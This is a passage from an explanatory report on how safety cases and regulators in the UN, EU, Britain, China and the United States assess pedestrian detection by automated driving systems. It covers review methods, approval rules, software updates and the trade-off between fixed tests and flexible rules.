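Defenders of safety cases first point to independent review, which requires reviewers with the time and incentive to find mistakes. The Nimrod case had an independent adviser, who approved it without examining it properly. Having reviewers work separately and then comparing their lists helps to estimate how many problems they missed. If one finds 20 problems, another finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists, a standard estimate of the total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. They have found 25 between them, so about five remain. The SMIRK team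 used estimates of this type when it inspected its requirements. The estimate will be too low if both reviewers tend to miss the same problems.

A second answer is to give each claim a measurement, called a safety performance indicator in UL 4600. If the claim is that the car detects 99.9 per cent of pedestrians by 30 metres, about ten in every 10,000 should be detected late. A week with 25 late detections among 10,000 pedestrians would make the claim very doubtful, even if nobody was hurt. Engineers can find late detections by checking recordings for when each person first came into view. Like a count of near misses, this count needs an independent record of people the car never detected.

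The third reply is to keep revising the case after the cars are on the road. ISO 21448's table of contents lists a section on the operating phase, and the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association wants companies to analyse the root cause of each incident and feed the result back into the design. Waymo's failures around school buses show how much depends on what the company measures. The claim that its cars stay stopped for a loading bus became false because of the August 2025 update, and again after the correction because a remote agent gave a wrong answer. Counting every car that drove on while a bus still had its stop arms out could have caught both failures, whereas checking only for the original planning error would have missed the second.

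## Who approves these vehicles, and what must be shown about perception?

In the European Union, Britain and China, a public authority must approve a car with an automated driving system (ADS) before a company may put it into service. The usual method is type approval. The authority examines one version of the vehicle and the manufacturer's safety evidence, and if it approves, the manufacturer may build more of the same type. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars, and the federal government investigates if something seems wrong.

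### The United Nations rules

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum in Geneva adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the member governments voted on the same rules twice because they belong to two overlapping treaties. Countries in the 1958 agreement recognise one another's approvals, so a manufacturer can sell a car approved in one of them in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 agreement, which has no such arrangement.

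Neither version binds a manufacturer yet. The 1998 version, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, applies only where a country writes it into its own law. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each country should start that process or explain in writing why it can't. The law firm Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not adopt the text (*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). The 1958 version, UN Regulation No. 185, is still a draft. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the parties six months to object. Unless more than a fifth object, the Regulation will enter into force at the end of January 2027.

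The draft global regulation requires that an automated driving system "shall detect and respond to objects and events relevant to its performance" of the driving task. Sidley notes that the text sets no numerical performance requirements. It therefore doesn't specify how far away the car must detect a pedestrian, in what light, or how often it may miss one. The manufacturer must propose such figures in a safety case and support them with simulation, track tests and road tests. The authority judges this evidence and may demand audits, demonstrations or more tests. Once the cars are in service, the manufacturer must monitor them, record safety-related data and report safety-relevant events to the authorities.

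The car must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Under the draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers explain how they apply this standard, and no method is preferred. The choice of method can decide whether a car passes. After the Santa Monica collision, for example, an authority might have passed Waymo's car if it compared only reactions, but failed it if it also compared approach speeds.

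The governments are planning a second phase, with final drafts due by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In October 2026 the European Commission proposed adding an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet. Such a plan would apply to events like the mass stoppage of robotaxis in Wuhan.

### What the European Union requires

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) has been in force since 15 September 2022. It covers fully automated vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area (such as robotaxis) or along a fixed route, as well as cars that park themselves. Each member state still decides whether and how such vehicles may operate on its roads, so type approval alone does not let a company open a service.

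The Regulation treats perception errors as hazards even when no part has failed. Its definition of "operational safety" covers missed and false detections, and disturbances such as fog, rain, shadows and sunlight. Annex II lists what the car must detect and respond to, including pedestrians, cyclists, wheelchair users and lost cargo. The manufacturer must describe the car's sensors, maps and positioning, explain which scenarios it tested, and declare that the vehicle is free from unreasonable risk. The evidence is then assessed by the approval authority or its technical service, a testing organisation that the authority appoints. After approval, the manufacturer must report data on how the cars perform in service.

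"Unreasonable risk" means more risk than a manually driven vehicle would pose in comparable services and situations. A note in Annex II gives an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation. At an average of 25 mph, this would be 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, well under half the American rate of 1.09. Demonstrating at 95 per cent confidence that a vehicle meets this limit would take 30 million hours of driving without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would need 34 years, so the manufacturer has to rely mainly on tests and argument.

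A remote operator may confirm a manoeuvre that the ADS proposes while the car is stationary, but may not drive the car. This restriction alone would not have prevented the Austin school-bus incident of January 2026, because the remote agent only answered a question.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended these rules from 24 March 2026. It added separate technical requirements for automated valet parking and, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026), removed the limit on vehicle numbers for this use. Driver assistance comes under other rules, chiefly UN Regulation No. 171.

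### How the AI Act reaches a pedestrian detector

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, including data governance, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. These requirements reach cars indirectly, through the detailed vehicle rules. According to Fernández Llorca and colleagues (2025) in *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI*, the European Commission must incorporate the requirements when it adopts or amends those rules. The Act's wording is somewhat weaker, requiring the Commission to take them "into account". Until the Commission incorporates them, a manufacturer seeking approval for a pedestrian detector follows the vehicle rules.

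It is also unclear which parts of a car's software count as a "safety component". The AI Act's definition includes any component whose failure endangers people, so a pedestrian detector fits. But EU machinery law uses the term for parts that a machine can work without, such as a sensor that stops a machine when somebody comes too close. A robotaxi cannot drive without detecting people, so its detector would fall outside that definition. Fernández Llorca and colleagues argue that regulators need to define which AI systems in a vehicle count as safety components.

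They also examine how to test vehicles for cybersecurity, transparency, robustness and fairness, and conclude that both driver assistance and ADS need new testing methods. Their analysis is expert judgement, based on a workshop with 21 academics and further work by a smaller group. For perception, a security audit could check whether a laser can remove a pedestrian from the lidar data. Transparency would help investigators establish whether a car braked because it recognised a person. A robustness test could measure how well a predictor trained in one city forecasts pedestrians' movements in another. Fairness would require separate miss rates for groups such as children and wheelchair users.

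### Britain's safety principles

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 became law on 20 May 2024, but most of its scheme depends on further regulations. The government has been aiming for full implementation in the second half of 2027, with pilots of passenger services starting earlier under a separate permit scheme.

Under the Act, the government may authorise a car only if it can drive itself "safely and legally". This means driving to an acceptably safe standard and with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law. Ministers must also issue a statement of safety principles that aims to ensure that authorised cars are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that their use makes Britain's roads safer overall.

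The first aim is stricter than matching the average driver. The second protects pedestrians and cyclists as well as passengers. But a robotaxi service that prevented crashes between cars while injuring more cyclists could still meet the second aim if total casualties fell, unless the principles also require separate results for each group. The Act sets no test of perception, which leaves much to the detailed rules.

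After authorisation, the company behind the driving system remains responsible for how the car drives. Ministers must monitor the cars' performance and publish reports, and specialist inspectors can investigate incidents without assigning blame. A company commits an offence if it withholds safety information that the authorities require, so it could be prosecuted for withholding such information about a crash like Cruise's.

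### China's permits and national standard

China has mostly relied on permits for particular companies, vehicles and places. National rules for road testing, in force since 1 September 2021, require a report from an independent testing body. The standard tests include recognising and responding to pedestrians and cyclists. Cities then decide where companies may test and carry passengers. In December 2025, the industry ministry approved the first two Level 3 car models for limited use in Beijing and Chongqing.

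A mandatory national standard will add more uniform requirements. *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (王, 2026) reported in June 2026 that the standard had been drafted and was going through approval. It includes standardised test scenarios and the UN's combination of different kinds of evidence. The ministry says it will set more detailed requirements for Level 3 and Level 4 than the global regulation does, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026).

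### The United States: certify first, investigate later

American manufacturers certify that their cars meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. No standard specifies how well an ADS must detect people, so a robotaxi with ordinary mirrors, pedals and a steering wheel can enter service without NHTSA reviewing any evidence about its perception. If the agency suspects a defect, it can demand documents, test vehicles and order a recall, although most manufacturers recall vehicles without being ordered to. Before ordering a recall, the agency must show that the defect creates an unreasonable risk, which can take years. For example, NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving in poor visibility was still under way in October 2026, nearly three years after the pedestrian's death that helped prompt it.

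NHTSA included fixed pedestrian tests in Standard No. 127, its 2024 rule on automatic emergency braking. Cars must brake in time to avoid touching pedestrian dummies. The tests include a child running out from behind parked vehicles in daylight and an adult in the dark. The rule as issued applies to most new light vehicles from 1 September 2029, but a car industry association challenged it in court in January 2025, so the date may change. Passing would show that a car can brake in these situations, which is only a small part of what an automated driving system has to do.

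A car without human controls may need an exemption from standards written for human drivers. The law generally allows up to 2,500 exempt vehicles per manufacturer a year, and NHTSA can attach conditions. In 2026, NHTSA granted Zoox an exemption that allowed it to charge for rides in its purpose-built robotaxi, according to the Los Angeles Times. NHTSA has to weigh safety before it grants an exemption, but an exemption is not a type approval of the car's perception. More often, regulators examine a vehicle only after its launch. Tesla launched its Cybercab in Austin in September 2026, and regulators then began to investigate whether the company had certified it properly.

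A 2021 standing order, which NHTSA relaxed in June 2025, requires companies to report certain crashes involving an ADS or Level 2 driver assistance. They have five days to report a crash that kills someone or hits a pedestrian or cyclist. NHTSA publishes the reports, but the Los Angeles Times found that the agency had redacted locations and other details from those on Los Angeles crashes. The order also doesn't require companies to report how far their cars have driven.

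States control access to the road. In California, a robotaxi company needs a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to operate without a driver, and another from the Public Utilities Commission to carry passengers. The company certifies that it has tested the vehicle and considers it safe, but the DMV does not run its own perception test. The state can suspend a permit quickly, as it did with Cruise's driverless permit 22 days after the San Francisco crash. Since July 2026, California police have also been able to issue a notice to the company when its driverless car breaks a traffic law. Cities have much less power, and San Diego's council voted in September to ask the state for authority over when and how robotaxis operate there.

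Congress may change this division of powers. According to Sidley, the SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in February 2026, would expand NHTSA's authority over ADS and aims to replace differing state rules with a federal framework. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance. A consultation running from 31 July 2026 to July 2027 lists safety cases, remote assistance and work zones among the possible chapters.

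### Testing, updates and publication

| Rules | Does an outsider test perception? | Does a software update need fresh approval? | Must failures be published? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, and UN Regulation No. 185 | The authority assesses the evidence and can require tests | Yes, if it affects what the authority approved | No, companies report to the authorities |
| Britain | The government assesses the car, but detailed rules are still to come | Depends on those rules | Ministers must publish monitoring reports |
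| China | Yes, for a road-testing permit | Yes, for functions at Level 3 or above | No general duty to publish |
| United States (federal) | No, not before an ADS enters service | No | Yes, for reportable crashes and recalls, with redactions |
| California | No, the company certifies its own tests | Only for certain changes, such as driving on new types of road | Yes, for crashes |

A software update can make a car more dangerous, as Waymo's August 2025 update did around school buses. EU law ties an approval to an identification number for the relevant software, so the authority can check which version a car is running. Under the UN's existing rules on updates, the manufacturer must determine whether an update affects the approval. Retraining a neural network creates a new version that must be validated again and released in a controlled way, according to a document summarised by GlobalAutoRegs.

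However, requiring new approval can delay a repair. Waymo installed its school-bus fix across its fleet within 12 days. If an authority had taken three months to approve the fix, Waymo would have had to withdraw the cars or keep running them with a known fault. A sensible rule would let companies release urgent safety fixes immediately, perhaps with lower speeds or fewer routes, while the authority checks them.

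The United States requires the least evidence about perception before deployment but publishes the most about failures afterwards. Outsiders learned about Zoox's problem with smoke and Waymo's with flooded roads from recall filings. European authorities may receive equally detailed reports, but researchers can't use them to compare companies unless somebody publishes them.

### Flexible rules or fixed tests?

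Supporters of flexible rules argue that no list of tests can cover everything that happens on an open street. Rules that favour no one technology also let a camera-only company and one that uses lidar prove their claims in different ways. Siddartha Khastgir, in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), praises this approach and expects the common rules to prevent the fragmented national rules that have made extra work for developers. Fixed tests also encourage manufacturers to prepare only for those tests, which is why Euro NCAP added variations to its own.

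UN Regulation No. 157, which covers Level 3 lane keeping, shows how narrow a fixed test can be. It requires the car to avoid an unobstructed pedestrian crossing at no more than 5 km/h. That test covers neither a child running at 3 metres per second (about 11 km/h) nor a child hidden behind a van.

One argument for fixed tests is that safety cases are weak because companies write them about their own products. A chair of the drafting group told a UN session in March 2026 that the new rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). An authority therefore needs enough expertise to find the flaws in a long technical argument. Under the 1958 agreement, the manufacturer can also choose which country to apply in, so one lenient authority could let a poor detector onto roads in many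 countries. A fixed test makes such leniency harder, because everyone can see whether the car hit the dummy.

A small set of tests mainly exposes bad systems. A car that fails to brake for one pedestrian dummy in ten has an 88 per cent chance of failing at least once in 20 independent runs. A car that fails once in 1,000 has a 98 per cent chance of passing all 20, although that failure rate could still be far too high for a city fleet. Fixed tests therefore work best as a minimum requirement alongside the safety case, as China plans. An authority could stop manufacturers tuning their cars to the test by choosing the dummy, lighting and obstructions at random on the day.
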